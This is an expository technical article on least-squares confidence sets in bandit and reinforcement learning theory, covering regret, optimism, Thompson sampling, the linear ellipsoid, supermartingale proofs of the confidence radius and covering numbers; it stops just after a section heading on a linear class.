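# Least-squares confidence sets and the eluder dimension in reinforcement learning

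## The learning problem and what a confidence set is for

A learner that works by trial and error must choose actions before it knows what they are worth. One approach is to fit a function to the rewards seen so far by least squares, and to keep every candidate function that predicts those rewards almost as well as the best fit. These functions form a least-squares confidence set, and the learner acts on the most favourable one. Theorists use such sets to prove limits on how much reward a learner loses while it learns, both in bandit problems, where an action brings only an immediate reward, and in reinforcement learning, where an action also changes the situation in which the next one is taken. The eluder dimension measures how hard a collection of candidate functions is to explore. It is roughly the number of times in a row that a new action can surprise a learner that already predicts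 the earlier ones well. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced the eluder dimension and showed how to construct the confidence sets for an arbitrary collection of functions.

### Bandits, noise and regret

The bandit problem takes its name from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In each of $T$ rounds the learner picks an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives a reward

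$$r_t = f^*(a_t) + \eta_t ,$$

where $f^*$ is a fixed function that the learner does not know and $\eta_t$ is noise. The learner never finds out what the other actions would have paid that round. A doctor who prescribes one treatment sees how the patient responds to it, and has to guess how the patient would have responded to another.

The usual assumption on the noise is that it is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$. This means that for every real number $\lambda$

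$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \eta_t} \mid \text{past rounds}, a_t\right] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2} .$$

The right-hand side is the exact value for a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the condition means that the noise has tails no heavier than that Gaussian's. It also implies that the noise has mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$. Zero-mean noise that stays within an interval of length $2\sigma$ satisfies the condition, so a reward that is always 0 or 1 is covered. The conditioning matters because the learner picks $a_t$ based on earlier rewards, and so on earlier noise. The assumption guarantees that the new noise still has mean zero whatever the learner picked.

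Regret is the reward lost by not playing the best action from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f^*(a) - f^*(a_t) \right).$$

The formula compares mean rewards, so noise in the observed rewards does not count. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most $T$. A learner is learning if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, because its average regret per round then goes to zero.

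Always playing the action that looks best so far does not achieve this. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example with two actions. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average of 3/4 is better. Suppose the learner tries each action once and from then on plays the one with the higher observed average. With probability 1/4, the second action pays 0 on its only trial, the learner never plays it again, and the regret grows by 1/4 every round. More data does not correct the mistake, because it all comes from the first action.

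### Contexts and states

In a contextual bandit the learner sees side information $x_t$, called the context, before it acts. For the doctor, $x_t$ is the patient's history. The mean reward is now $f^*(x_t, a_t)$. A policy maps each context to an action, and regret measures the loss against the best policy, which picks the best action for each context rather than one best action overall. Russo and Van Roy treat this case as a plain bandit by taking the pair $(x,a)$ as the action and letting the set of available actions change from round to round. This is useful because most of what follows depends only on the points at which the learner evaluates its functions. A point can be an action, a context with an action, or a state with an action.

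In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions affect which situation comes next. The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, in which each episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner is in a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h$, and moves to a new state $s_{h+1}$ drawn from a distribution $P_h(\cdot \mid s_h, a_h)$. The process is called Markov because this distribution depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. A policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_H)$ is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each state at each step.

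The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. Value functions record the same thing from any intermediate point onwards:

$$Q^{\pi}_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\middle|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a\right], \qquad V^{\pi}_h(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h'=h}^{H} r_{h'} \,\middle|\, s_h = s\right].$$

Write $Q^*_h$ and $V^*_h$ for the largest values that any policy can reach. They satisfy the Bellman equation

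$$Q^*_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_h + \max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a') \,\middle|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a \right], \qquad Q^*_{H+1} = 0 .$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the best value available from the next state. Someone who knows the rewards and transitions can therefore compute $Q^*_h$ backwards from the last step and obtain an optimal policy by taking the action with the largest $Q^*_h$ in each state. The right-hand side makes sense for any function in place of $Q^*_{h+1}$, and the Bellman operator maps that function to the resulting right-hand side.

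A learner who does not know the rewards and transitions has to discover them over $T$ episodes. It chooses a policy $\pi_t$ for episode $t$, and its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[ V^*_1(s_1) - V^{\pi_t}_1(s_1) \right],$$

with the expectation over the starting state. With $H=1$ and a single state this is the bandit again, and with $H=1$ and many states it is a contextual bandit whose contexts come from a fixed distribution.

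Exploration is harder here than in a bandit. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock" in which one of two actions moves the learner along a chain and the other ends the attempt, with a reward only at the far end. A learner that picks actions uniformly at random reaches the reward on average once in $2^H$ episodes, which for $H = 30$ is about once in a billion. Random exploration only slows a bandit learner down, but it is impractical on this problem when $H$ is large, so the learner needs a systematic way to decide what to try.

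### Function classes and realizability

With $A$ unrelated actions, a good algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With a million actions, this bound is uninformative until $T$ exceeds a million. Running a separate bandit for each of $K$ contexts gives regret of about $\sqrt{AKT}$, and $K$ can be very large, since a doctor, for example, may never see the same medical history twice.

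The learner can get around this by using one observation to learn about many points. It starts from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, a set of candidate functions such as all linear functions of some features or all functions that a given neural network architecture can compute. The assumption that $f^* \in \mathcal{F}$ is called realizability. In Markov decision processes, the candidates may instead be transition models or value functions, and realizability then means that the true model or the optimal value function is among them.

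Realizability alone does not guarantee low regret. Russo and Van Roy give an example in which the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, and each candidate function equals 1 at a single number $\theta$ and 0 everywhere else. The true function is in the class, and the class has just one parameter. But if $\theta$ is uniformly random, every guess misses with probability 1, and each miss rules out only the number guessed, so any algorithm has regret $T$ over $T$ rounds. A general regret bound must therefore depend on more about the class than its number of parameters.

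### Optimism and posterior sampling

Suppose that at the start of round $t$ the learner has a subset $\mathcal{F}_t \subseteq \mathcal{F}$ of candidates that are still plausible given the data so far. This is the confidence set. Optimism means acting as if the most favourable function in it were true:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} U_t(a), \qquad U_t(a) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(a).$$

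The matching lower bound is $L_t(a) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t} f(a)$. The width of the confidence set at $a$ is $w_t(a) = U_t(a) - L_t(a)$, the most that two plausible functions can differ at $a$.

The reason for acting this way fits in three lines. Let $a^*$ be the best action, and suppose that $f^* \in \mathcal{F}_t$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
f^*(a^*) &\le U_t(a^*) && \text{because } f^* \in \mathcal{F}_t,\\
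U_t(a^*) &\le U_t(a_t) && \text{because } a_t \text{ maximises } U_t,\\
f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_t) &\le U_t(a_t) - L_t(a_t) = w_t(a_t) && \text{because } f^*(a_t) \ge L_t(a_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

So the regret of the round is at most the width at the action the learner chose, and this bound does not involve $a^*$. The learner can be badly wrong about the best action without incurring regret, as long as the plausible functions agree about the action it takes. If they disagree, the learner may lose reward, but it also collects an observation at that action. Total regret is at most the sum of these widths over time.

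The inequality is guaranteed only when $f^*$ is in the set. In a round where it is not, the loss can be as large as the rewards allow, so a proof has to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $f^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}_t$ in every round. Taking $\mathcal{F}_t = \mathcal{F}$ would satisfy this trivially under realizability, but the widths would never shrink.

With finitely many unrelated actions, the confidence set is one interval per action, centred on the action's average reward, with width shrinking like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ plays. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm applies optimism by playing the action whose interval has the highest upper end, and it achieves the $\sqrt{AT}$ rate up to logarithms. In the two-action example, UCB would return to the neglected action, because an interval based on one observation is wide.

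Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, has no explicit optimism and needs no confidence set to run. Thompson proposed it in 1933. The learner starts with a prior distribution over $\mathcal{F}$ and updates it to a posterior as rewards come in. Each round, it draws one function at random from the posterior and plays the best action for that function. Russo and Van Roy proved that its regret, averaged over the prior, still obeys a decomposition like the one for optimism, for every sequence of upper bounds $U_t$ computed from the data. This holds because, given the past, the sampled action and the true best action have the same distribution, so $U_t$ has the same average at both. The regret bound for posterior sampling can therefore use the best confidence set anyone could construct, even one that appears only in the proof, whereas the bound for an optimistic learner depends on the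 set it actually uses.

Sampling can also be easier to compute than optimism. When rewards are linear and the actions fill a polytope (a region cut out by linear inequalities), Russo and Van Roy point out that choosing the best action for the sampled function is an ordinary linear program, while the optimistic step of the standard linear algorithm is NP-hard. However, the learner must have a prior, and the guarantee holds on average over that prior, not for each $f^*$.

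### The linear ellipsoid

The best-understood confidence set that shares information between actions belongs to the linear bandit. Each action has a known feature vector $\phi(a) \in \mathbb{R}^d$, and the mean reward is $f^*(a) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(a) \rangle$ for an unknown $\theta^*$. The learner computes the regularised least-squares estimate

$$\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} r_s\, \phi(a_s), \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \phi(a_s)\phi(a_s)^\top ,$$

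where $\lambda > 0$ is a small constant. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved that with high probability, in all rounds at once, $\theta^*$ lies in the ellipsoid

$$\left\{ \theta : (\theta - \hat\theta_t)^\top V_t\, (\theta - \hat\theta_t) \le \rho_t^2 \right\},$$

with a radius $\rho_t$ that depends on the noise level, the dimension and the required confidence. The matrix $V_t$ records how much the learner has explored in each direction, and the ellipsoid is short where it has explored a lot. The width at an action is $2\rho_t \sqrt{\phi(a)^\top V_t^{-1} \phi(a)}$.

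Suppose that $d=2$, $\lambda = 1$, and the learner has played only one action, with features $(1,0)$, ninety-nine times. Then $V_t$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The square root in the width is 0.1 for this action and 1 for an action with features $(0,1)$. For an untried action with features $(0.5, 0)$ it is 0.05, so an untried action can have a smaller width than one the learner has played many times.

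Proving that the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ is awkward because the learner chooses its actions in response to past noise, so the data are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list three earlier papers that went wrong by overlooking this. Their own argument leans on linearity at the first step. Substituting the model into the formula for $\hat\theta_t$ gives

$$\hat\theta_t - \theta^* = V_t^{-1}\left( S_t - \lambda\theta^* \right), \qquad S_t = \sum_{s<t} \eta_s\, \phi(a_s),$$

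and all the noise the learner has ever seen enters through one vector $S_t$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The main theorem is a bound on the length of $S_t$, measured relative to $V_t$.

Replacing the confidence set in an existing optimistic algorithm with a smaller one, while keeping the optimistic principle, improved the regret bound by roughly a factor $\sqrt{\log T}$. The reported experiments, which included a two-dimensional problem run for 10,000 rounds, showed an order-of-magnitude improvement over the old set. More recently, *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) also uses an ellipsoid around the estimated parameter, for noise that is not independent and identically distributed.

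### When there is no parameter vector

A general function class may be just a list of functions, with no parameters to put an ellipsoid around. Even when there are parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, the predictions are not linear in them, the noise can no longer be summarized by a single vector $S_t$, and two distant settings of the weights may compute the same function. An ellipsoid around a suitable estimate still works if the reward is an increasing function $g$ of $\langle \theta^*, \phi(a)\rangle$. However, the regret bound that Russo and Van Roy derive from it is larger by the ratio of the steepest slope of $g$ to the flattest, which is very large if $g$ is nearly flat anywhere. The bound also requires a set phase of exploration at the start.

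What does carry over is easier to see after rewriting the ellipsoid. Leaving aside the $\lambda$ term, the quadratic form in its definition is

$$(\theta - \hat\theta_t)^\top \Big( \sum_{s<t} \phi(a_s)\phi(a_s)^\top \Big) (\theta - \hat\theta_t) = \sum_{s<t} \left( f_\theta(a_s) - f_{\hat\theta_t}(a_s) \right)^2 ,$$

where $f_\theta(a) = \langle \theta, \phi(a) \rangle$. The right-hand side compares the predictions of two functions at the actions already played, and it makes sense for any functions at all. So for a general class the learner can take the function $\hat f_t$ with the smallest squared prediction error and keep every $f \in \mathcal{F}$ whose summed squared difference from $\hat f_t$ on past points is at most some number $\beta$. This is the least-squares confidence set.

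The linear formulas gave two things that we now have to work out separately. One is how large $\beta$ must be for the set to contain the true function, when there is no vector $S_t$ to bound and possibly infinitely many candidates might fit the noise by chance. The other is how fast the width shrinks at the points the learner visits. Functions in the set only have to agree on past points, but regret depends on how far they disagree at the next one, and for some classes agreement on past points puts almost no limit on that disagreement.

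## Why the true function stays close to the least-squares fit

When the function class is finite, the size of β depends on how easily a wrong function can fit the data better than the true one. Noise can make this happen for a while, but the probability falls exponentially the more the wrong function's predictions differ from the true function's at the points visited so far. Russo and Van Roy used this to derive a value of β, with a proof that uses nothing about the functions except their predictions at those points.

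### The fit, the distance and the set

Before round $t$ the learner has seen $t-1$ points and their rewards. The loss of a function is its summed squared prediction error on them, and the least-squares fit is the function in the class with the smallest loss:

$$L_t(f) = \sum_{s<t} \left(f(a_s) - r_s\right)^2, \qquad \hat f_t \in \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F} L_t(f).$$

The empirical squared distance compares two functions with each other and does not involve the rewards:

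$$D_t(f,g) = \sum_{s<t} \left(f(a_s) - g(a_s)\right)^2 .$$

In this notation the confidence set from the previous section is a ball around the fit,

$$\mathcal F_t = \left\{ f \in \mathcal F : D_t(f, \hat f_t) \le \beta \right\}.$$

The learner can compute all of this, but not $D_t(\hat f_t, f^*)$, because it does not know $f^*$. The true function belongs to $\mathcal F_t$ exactly when $D_t(\hat f_t, f^*) \le \beta$, so we need a β that satisfies this inequality in every round, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

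### One wrong function against the true one

Fix a function $f$ before any data arrive, and write $\Delta_s = f(a_s) - f^*(a_s)$ for its error at the point visited in round $s$. The reward is $r_s = f^*(a_s) + \eta_s$, so the true function's squared error in that round is $\eta_s^2$, while the squared error of $f$ is $(\Delta_s - \eta_s)^2$. Subtracting gives

$$\left(f^*(a_s) - r_s\right)^2 - \left(f(a_s) - r_s\right)^2 = -\Delta_s^2 + 2\Delta_s\eta_s .$$

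The $\eta_s^2$ terms cancel. This matters because they are the largest part of both losses and would otherwise swamp the comparison. Summing over past rounds,

$$L_t(f^*) - L_t(f) = -D_t(f,f^*) + 2\sum_{s<t}\Delta_s\eta_s .$$

The wrong function has the smaller loss only if the noise sum on the right is larger than the squared distance. The noise sum has mean zero, and if the errors $\Delta_s$ were fixed numbers, its standard deviation would be at most $2\sigma\sqrt{D_t(f,f^*)}$. The squared distance therefore grows faster than the noise sum.

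Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1, so we can take $\sigma = 0.5$, and that $f$ is off by 0.1 at every point. After 100 rounds the squared distance is 1 and the noise sum has a standard deviation of up to 1, so $f$ may easily fit the data better than the true function. After 2,000 rounds the squared distance is 20 and the standard deviation is at most about 4.5. For $f$ to fit better, the noise sum would have to be more than four standard deviations from its mean.

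In general, when the squared distance is $D$, the noise has to be at least $\sqrt{D}/(2\sigma)$ times its standard deviation. For sub-Gaussian noise, the probability of this is at most $e^{-D/(8\sigma^2)}$. This nearly completes the argument for a single round with points fixed in advance. But the learner chooses each point after seeing earlier noise, so $D$ is random, and the bound has to hold in every round.

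### A bound for all rounds at once

The proof handles both problems with a random quantity that starts at 1 and cannot grow on average. For a number $\lambda > 0$ (the free number in the sub-Gaussian condition, unrelated to the regulariser in the linear estimate), let

$$M_t = \exp\left( \sum_{s<t} \left( 2\lambda\Delta_s\eta_s - 2\lambda^2\sigma^2\Delta_s^2 \right) \right), \qquad M_1 = 1 .$$

At the moment the learner has chosen $a_t$ but not yet seen the reward, $\Delta_t$ is a known number, at least to someone who knows $f^*$. The only thing still random is $\eta_t$. Applying the sub-Gaussian condition with $2\lambda\Delta_t$ in the exponent gives

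$$\mathbb E\left[ e^{2\lambda\Delta_t\eta_t} \mid \text{past rounds}, a_t \right] \le e^{2\lambda^2\sigma^2\Delta_t^2} .$$

The second term in the exponent of $M$ cancels exactly this factor, so the expected value of $M_{t+1}$, given everything up to the choice of $a_t$, is at most $M_t$. A process with this property is a supermartingale. (Russo and Van Roy subtract the exact logarithm of the left-hand side instead, which makes the process a martingale with expected value exactly 1, and bring in the sub-Gaussian bound afterwards.)

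$M_t$ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin and never gets better than fair odds. The gambler's chance of ever holding $1/\delta$ coins is at most δ. To see why, let the gambler stop on first reaching $1/\delta$. The expected wealth is still at most 1, because stopping does not improve the odds, and a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 can reach $1/\delta$ with probability at most δ. This is the maximal inequality, and it covers all rounds together:

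$$\mathbb P\left( M_t < 1/\delta \ \text{ for all } t \right) \ge 1-\delta .$$

It remains to rewrite $M_t$ in terms of losses. By the expansion above, $2\sum_{s<t}\Delta_s\eta_s$ equals $L_t(f^*) - L_t(f) + D_t(f,f^*)$, so

$$\log M_t = \lambda\left(L_t(f^*) - L_t(f)\right) + \lambda\left(1 - 2\lambda\sigma^2\right) D_t(f,f^*) .$$

Whenever $M_t < 1/\delta$, dividing by λ and rearranging gives

$$L_t(f) \ge L_t(f^*) + \left(1-2\lambda\sigma^2\right) D_t(f,f^*) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac1\delta .$$

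Choosing $\lambda = 1/(4\sigma^2)$ gives Lemma 3 of Russo and Van Roy. For any fixed function $f$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_t(f) \ge L_t(f^*) + \tfrac12 D_t(f,f^*) - 4\sigma^2\log\frac1\delta \qquad \text{for all } t \text{ simultaneously.}$$

So a wrong function's loss exceeds the true function's by at least half the squared distance between them, minus an allowance for noise that does not grow with time.

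A larger λ shrinks the allowance $\frac1\lambda\log\frac1\delta$ but also shrinks the coefficient of the squared distance, which reaches zero at $\lambda = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. With Gaussian noise, $M_t$ at that λ is the likelihood ratio of $f$ to $f^*$. If $f$ has no more loss than $f^*$, the inequality bounds their squared distance by $\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda(1-2\lambda\sigma^2)}$. This bound is smallest at $\lambda = 1/(4\sigma^2)$, where it equals $8\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)$.

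This is also the distance at which the earlier estimate $e^{-D/(8\sigma^2)}$ equals δ, so covering every round and letting the learner choose its points as it goes does not increase this distance. The cruder approach of bounding the failure probability separately in each of $T$ rounds and adding the results would replace $1/\delta$ with $T/\delta$ inside the logarithm.

### Why adaptive data cause no trouble

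Adaptive choice distorts simple averages. In the two-action example of the previous section, the recorded average for the better action stays at 0 forever in a quarter of all runs, so its mean across runs is below the action's true mean.

The supermartingale argument requires only that each round's noise have mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails, conditional on the past and the current point, so it works even when sample averages are biased. The points can depend on past rewards in any way, and even an adversary who had seen all the earlier noise could choose them. The proof would fail if the choice of data depended on the noise of the same round, for example if a learner deleted an observation after seeing a disappointing reward.

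The argument also does not depend on how the learner picks its actions or on its goal. In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) study a learner that aims to sample from a distribution favouring high-reward actions rather than play the single best one. They use the same ball around the least-squares fit and call the construction classical and independent of the sampling objective.

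### From one function to the whole class

Lemma 3 concerns a function fixed before the data arrive. The least-squares fit is not such a function, because the learner selects it after seeing the noise, and it selects whichever function the noise has flattered most. The remedy is to make the lemma hold for every function in the class together. Apply it to each $f\in\mathcal F$ with failure probability $\delta/|\mathcal F|$ in place of δ. The probability that it fails for at least one of them is at most the sum, which is δ. This step is a union bound. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $f\in\mathcal F$ and all $t$,

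$$L_t(f) \ge L_t(f^*) + \tfrac12 D_t(f,f^*) - 4\sigma^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta} .$$

Because this now covers the whole class, it covers $\hat f_t$, whichever function that turns out to be. The true function is in the class too, and $\hat f_t$ has the smallest loss in the class, so $L_t(\hat f_t) \le L_t(f^*)$. Putting the two together,

$$\tfrac12 D_t(\hat f_t,f^*) \le 4\sigma^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad D_t(\hat f_t,f^*) \le 8\sigma^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta} .$$

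This gives the radius for a finite class:

$$\beta = 8\sigma^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta} .$$

With this β, the true function is in $\mathcal F_t$ in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. β does not depend on the number of actions or rounds. If the class is infinite, the formula makes β infinite, so a covering number must replace $|\mathcal F|$.

The proof uses realizability only in the step $L_t(\hat f_t) \le L_t(f^*)$. If $f^*$ lies outside the class, the fit may have a larger loss than $f^*$ by some amount $e_t$, and the same algebra gives $D_t(\hat f_t,f^*) \le \beta + 2e_t$. When the best function in the class differs from $f^*$ by ε at every point, $e_t$ can grow roughly like $\varepsilon^2 t$, so the fixed radius is eventually no longer guaranteed to be large enough, though this takes a long time when ε is small.

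The learner also has to choose δ. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ rounds can reach $T$ when the confidence set fails, so a failure probability of $1/T$ adds at most 1 to the expected regret. This is why Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh use the radius $8\sigma^2\log(2|\mathcal F|T)$ for finite classes. Their radius depends on $T$ only because of this choice of δ, since the lemma itself holds for all rounds at once.

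### What the radius allows in practice

Take 1,024 candidate functions, rewards of 0 or 1 (so $\sigma = 0.5$) and $\delta = 0.05$. Then

$$\beta = 8 \times 0.25 \times \log\frac{1024}{0.05} = 2\log 20{,}480 \approx 19.9 .$$

Each wrong function at this squared distance from the truth has a probability of at most 1/20,480 of fitting the data better than the truth does, so the probability that any of 1,024 such functions fits better is at most 5%. Doubling the number of functions adds only $2\log 2 \approx 1.4$ to β. With 1,024 functions and a run of $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, setting $\delta = 1/(2T)$ raises β to about 33.7.

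Suppose now that the learner has played one action 1,000 times. A function in the set can differ from the fit there by at most

$$\sqrt{19.9/1000} \approx 0.14 ,$$

and when the guarantee holds the true mean reward is also within 0.14 of the fit. The width of the set at this action is at most twice that, 0.28. A standard 95% interval for the mean of 1,000 rewards from a single action, with the sample size fixed beforehand, is about ±0.04 by Hoeffding's inequality. The confidence set is some three times looser at this one action because it has to allow for 1,024 candidates and for every round.

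With fewer plays the limit is much looser. After 10 plays it is 1.4, which excludes nothing if all functions take values between 0 and 1, and it drops below 1 only at the twentieth play. Lowering it to 0.01 by playing that action alone takes almost 200,000 plays. For the same reason, the biased average in the two-action example does no harm. A fit of 0 for an action whose true mean is 3/4 adds only about 0.56 to the squared distance after one play, so the true function stays in the set. The upper confidence bound for the neglected action stays high as long as some candidate in the set gives that action a high value.

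The bound of 0.14 comes from considering one action alone, but the limit of 19.9 applies to the squared differences summed over all visited points. Suppose the learner has played two actions 1,000 times each. A function that differs from the fit by 0.1 at one of them and agrees with it at the other has a squared distance of 10 and stays in the set. If it differs by 0.1 at both, its squared distance is 20 and it drops out, even though each difference is below 0.14.

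### Keeping functions by their loss instead

The learner can also define its set directly by the loss, without measuring distances from the fit:

$$\mathcal G_t = \left\{ f\in\mathcal F : L_t(f) \le L_t(\hat f_t) + 4\sigma^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta} \right\} .$$

The true function $f^*$ belongs to this set on the same event as before. If we apply the class-wide inequality to $\hat f_t$ and drop the nonnegative term $\frac12 D_t(\hat f_t, f^*)$, we get $L_t(f^*) \le L_t(\hat f_t) + 4\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, which is the membership condition.

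To see how far a member $f$ can be from the truth, note that its loss is at most $L_t(\hat f_t) + 4\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, and hence at most $L_t(f^*) + 4\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$. The class-wide inequality bounds the same loss from below. Combining them,

$$\tfrac12 D_t(f,f^*) \le 8\sigma^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_t(f,f^*) \le 16\sigma^2\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta} .$$

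Measured by the distance $\sqrt{D_t}$, every $f$ in the ball is within $\sqrt\beta$ of $\hat f_t$, and so is $f^*$. By the triangle inequality, $f$ and $f^*$ are within $2\sqrt\beta$ of each other. Their squared distance is therefore at most $4\beta = 32\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, which is twice the bound for the loss-level set.

For two arbitrary members, however, the ball gives the tighter bound. Any two functions in the ball are within $2\sqrt\beta$ of each other, because each is within $\sqrt\beta$ of the fit. For the loss-level set, the argument only shows that each member is close to $f^*$, so bounding the distance between two members requires going through $f^*$, which doubles the bound.

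| | Ball around the fit | Loss-level set |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ is a member if | $D_t(f,\hat f_t) \le 8\sigma^2\log(\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\delta)$ | $L_t(f) - L_t(\hat f_t) \le 4\sigma^2\log(\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\delta)$ |
| Squared distance from a member to $f^*$, at most | $32\sigma^2\log(\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\delta)$ | $16\sigma^2\log(\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\delta)$ |
| Squared distance between two members, at most | $32\sigma^2\log(\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\delta)$ | $64\sigma^2\log(\lvert\mathcal F\rvert/\delta)$ |
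| Largest error of a member after 1,000 plays of one action (1,024 functions, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05) | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Which set gives the better constant depends on the regret proof. The optimistic learner's regret in a round is at most $U_t(a_t) - f^*(a_t)$, the gap between one member of the set and the truth, and a proof that bounds this gap directly gets a better constant from the loss-level set. If the proof instead replaces $f^*(a_t)$ by the lower bound $L_t(a_t)$, as the three-line argument for optimism did, it compares two arbitrary members of the set, and the ball gives the better constant. The two sets differ only by a constant factor, so the dependence on $|\mathcal F|$ and $\delta$ is the same for both.

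The two shapes coincide in the unregularised linear model with no constraint on $\theta$. For any class,

$$L_t(f) - L_t(\hat f_t) = D_t(f,\hat f_t) + 2\sum_{s<t}\left(f(a_s)-\hat f_t(a_s)\right)\left(\hat f_t(a_s)-r_s\right),$$

and for an unconstrained linear fit the last sum is zero, because the residuals of linear least squares are orthogonal to every linear function of the features. The extra loss of a function is then exactly its squared distance from the fit, which is why the linear confidence set can be both an ellipsoid around the estimate and a set of nearly best fits. In a finite class the sum can have either sign, so a function may be near the fit and have a noticeably larger loss, or fit almost equally well and be some way off.

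### Error at visited points only

The bounds so far limit only a sum over the points the learner has visited. Two functions that agree at those points have a squared distance of 0, however much they differ elsewhere, and no choice of β can separate them. In the earlier example, where each function equals 1 at a single number, every function whose number the learner has not yet tried stays in the set until the learner finds the right number. The eluder dimension addresses this possible disagreement at unvisited points.

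If the points come from a fixed random source, a version of the same proof also covers points beyond those observed. Attias, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private*, consider contextual bandits with contexts drawn independently from one distribution and losses between 0 and 1. They bound an expected squared distance that, for each past round, averages the fit's squared error over all possible contexts and all actions the learner's policy might have picked, weighted by their probabilities. They show that this distance is at most $24\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$ in all rounds at once. Their proof follows the same steps, using a supermartingale, a maximal inequality, a union bound and the minimality of the fit.

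The random draw of contexts and actions now adds to the noise, so the sub-Gaussian calculation no longer suffices. Attias and colleagues instead use a Bernstein bound, which depends on the variance and range of the excess loss. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the constant is twelve times larger than in the empirical version's bound of $2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, so the limit for the 1,024 functions above rises from 19.9 to about 238. The new bound covers contexts the learner has never seen, but it still gives almost no weight to actions that past policies rarely chose, and an optimistic learner is often drawn to those actions.

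## How noise and covering numbers set the size of the confidence set

The finite-class radius grows with the number of candidate functions, so it is infinite for an infinite class, even one that contains only straight lines through the origin. But two functions that differ by a millionth at every point fit any data almost equally well, so the union bound need not count both. Counting only functions that differ noticeably gives a finite radius for many infinite classes.

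### Replacing the class by a finite cover

The covering number $N(\alpha)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of $\mathcal F$ is within $\alpha$ of one of them at every point. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of constant functions with values between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 0.01$, the fifty constants 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99 are enough. Two settings of a neural network's weights that compute the same function count once, because $N(\alpha)$ is a count of functions rather than parameter settings.

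Russo and Van Roy apply the union bound to the functions in the cover. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $g$ in the cover satisfies

$$L_t(g) \ge L_t(f^*) + \tfrac12 D_t(g,f^*) - 4\sigma^2\log\frac{N(\alpha)}{\delta} \qquad \text{for all } t .$$

The least-squares fit $\hat f_t$ is usually not in the cover, but some $g$ in the cover is within $\alpha$ of it everywhere. The proof replaces $\hat f_t$ with this $g$ and bounds the resulting error. Suppose all functions take values between 0 and $C$, and $\alpha \le C$. In round $s$, the replacement changes half the squared distance to $f^*$ by at most $2C\alpha + \alpha^2/2$ and the squared prediction error by at most $2\alpha|r_s| + 2C\alpha + \alpha^2$. Together these changes are at most $\alpha(6C + 2|r_s|)$. Since $|r_s| \le C + |\eta_s|$, the error in round $s$ is at most $\alpha(8C + 2|\eta_s|)$.

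Sub-Gaussian noise has no upper limit, but it rarely gets large. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $|\eta_s| \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\log(4s^2/\delta)}$ in every round $s$. The factor $s^2$ makes the failure probabilities of the individual rounds small enough to add up to at most δ. Adding the errors over $t$ rounds and doubling the result, as in the finite case, gives the radius for a general class:

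$$\beta_t = 8\sigma^2\log\frac{N(\alpha)}{\delta} + 2\alpha t\left(8C + \sqrt{8\sigma^2\log\frac{4t^2}{\delta}}\right).$$

The first term is the finite-class radius with $N(\alpha)$ in place of $|\mathcal F|$. The second accounts for the error from approximating functions by elements of the cover. The true function stays in the set in all rounds with probability at least $1-2\delta$, because the union bound over the cover and the bound on the noise each fail with probability at most $\delta$.

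A finer cover has more functions in it but a smaller replacement error. Russo and Van Roy set $\alpha = 1/t^2$, so the second term becomes $\frac2t(8C + \dots)$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. When $N(\alpha)$ is a power of $1/\alpha$, taking $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$ only doubles the logarithm. The guarantee covers all rounds only if $\alpha$ stays fixed, so a learner that plans to run for $T$ rounds should use $\alpha = 1/T^2$ from the start.

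### A linear class in numbers

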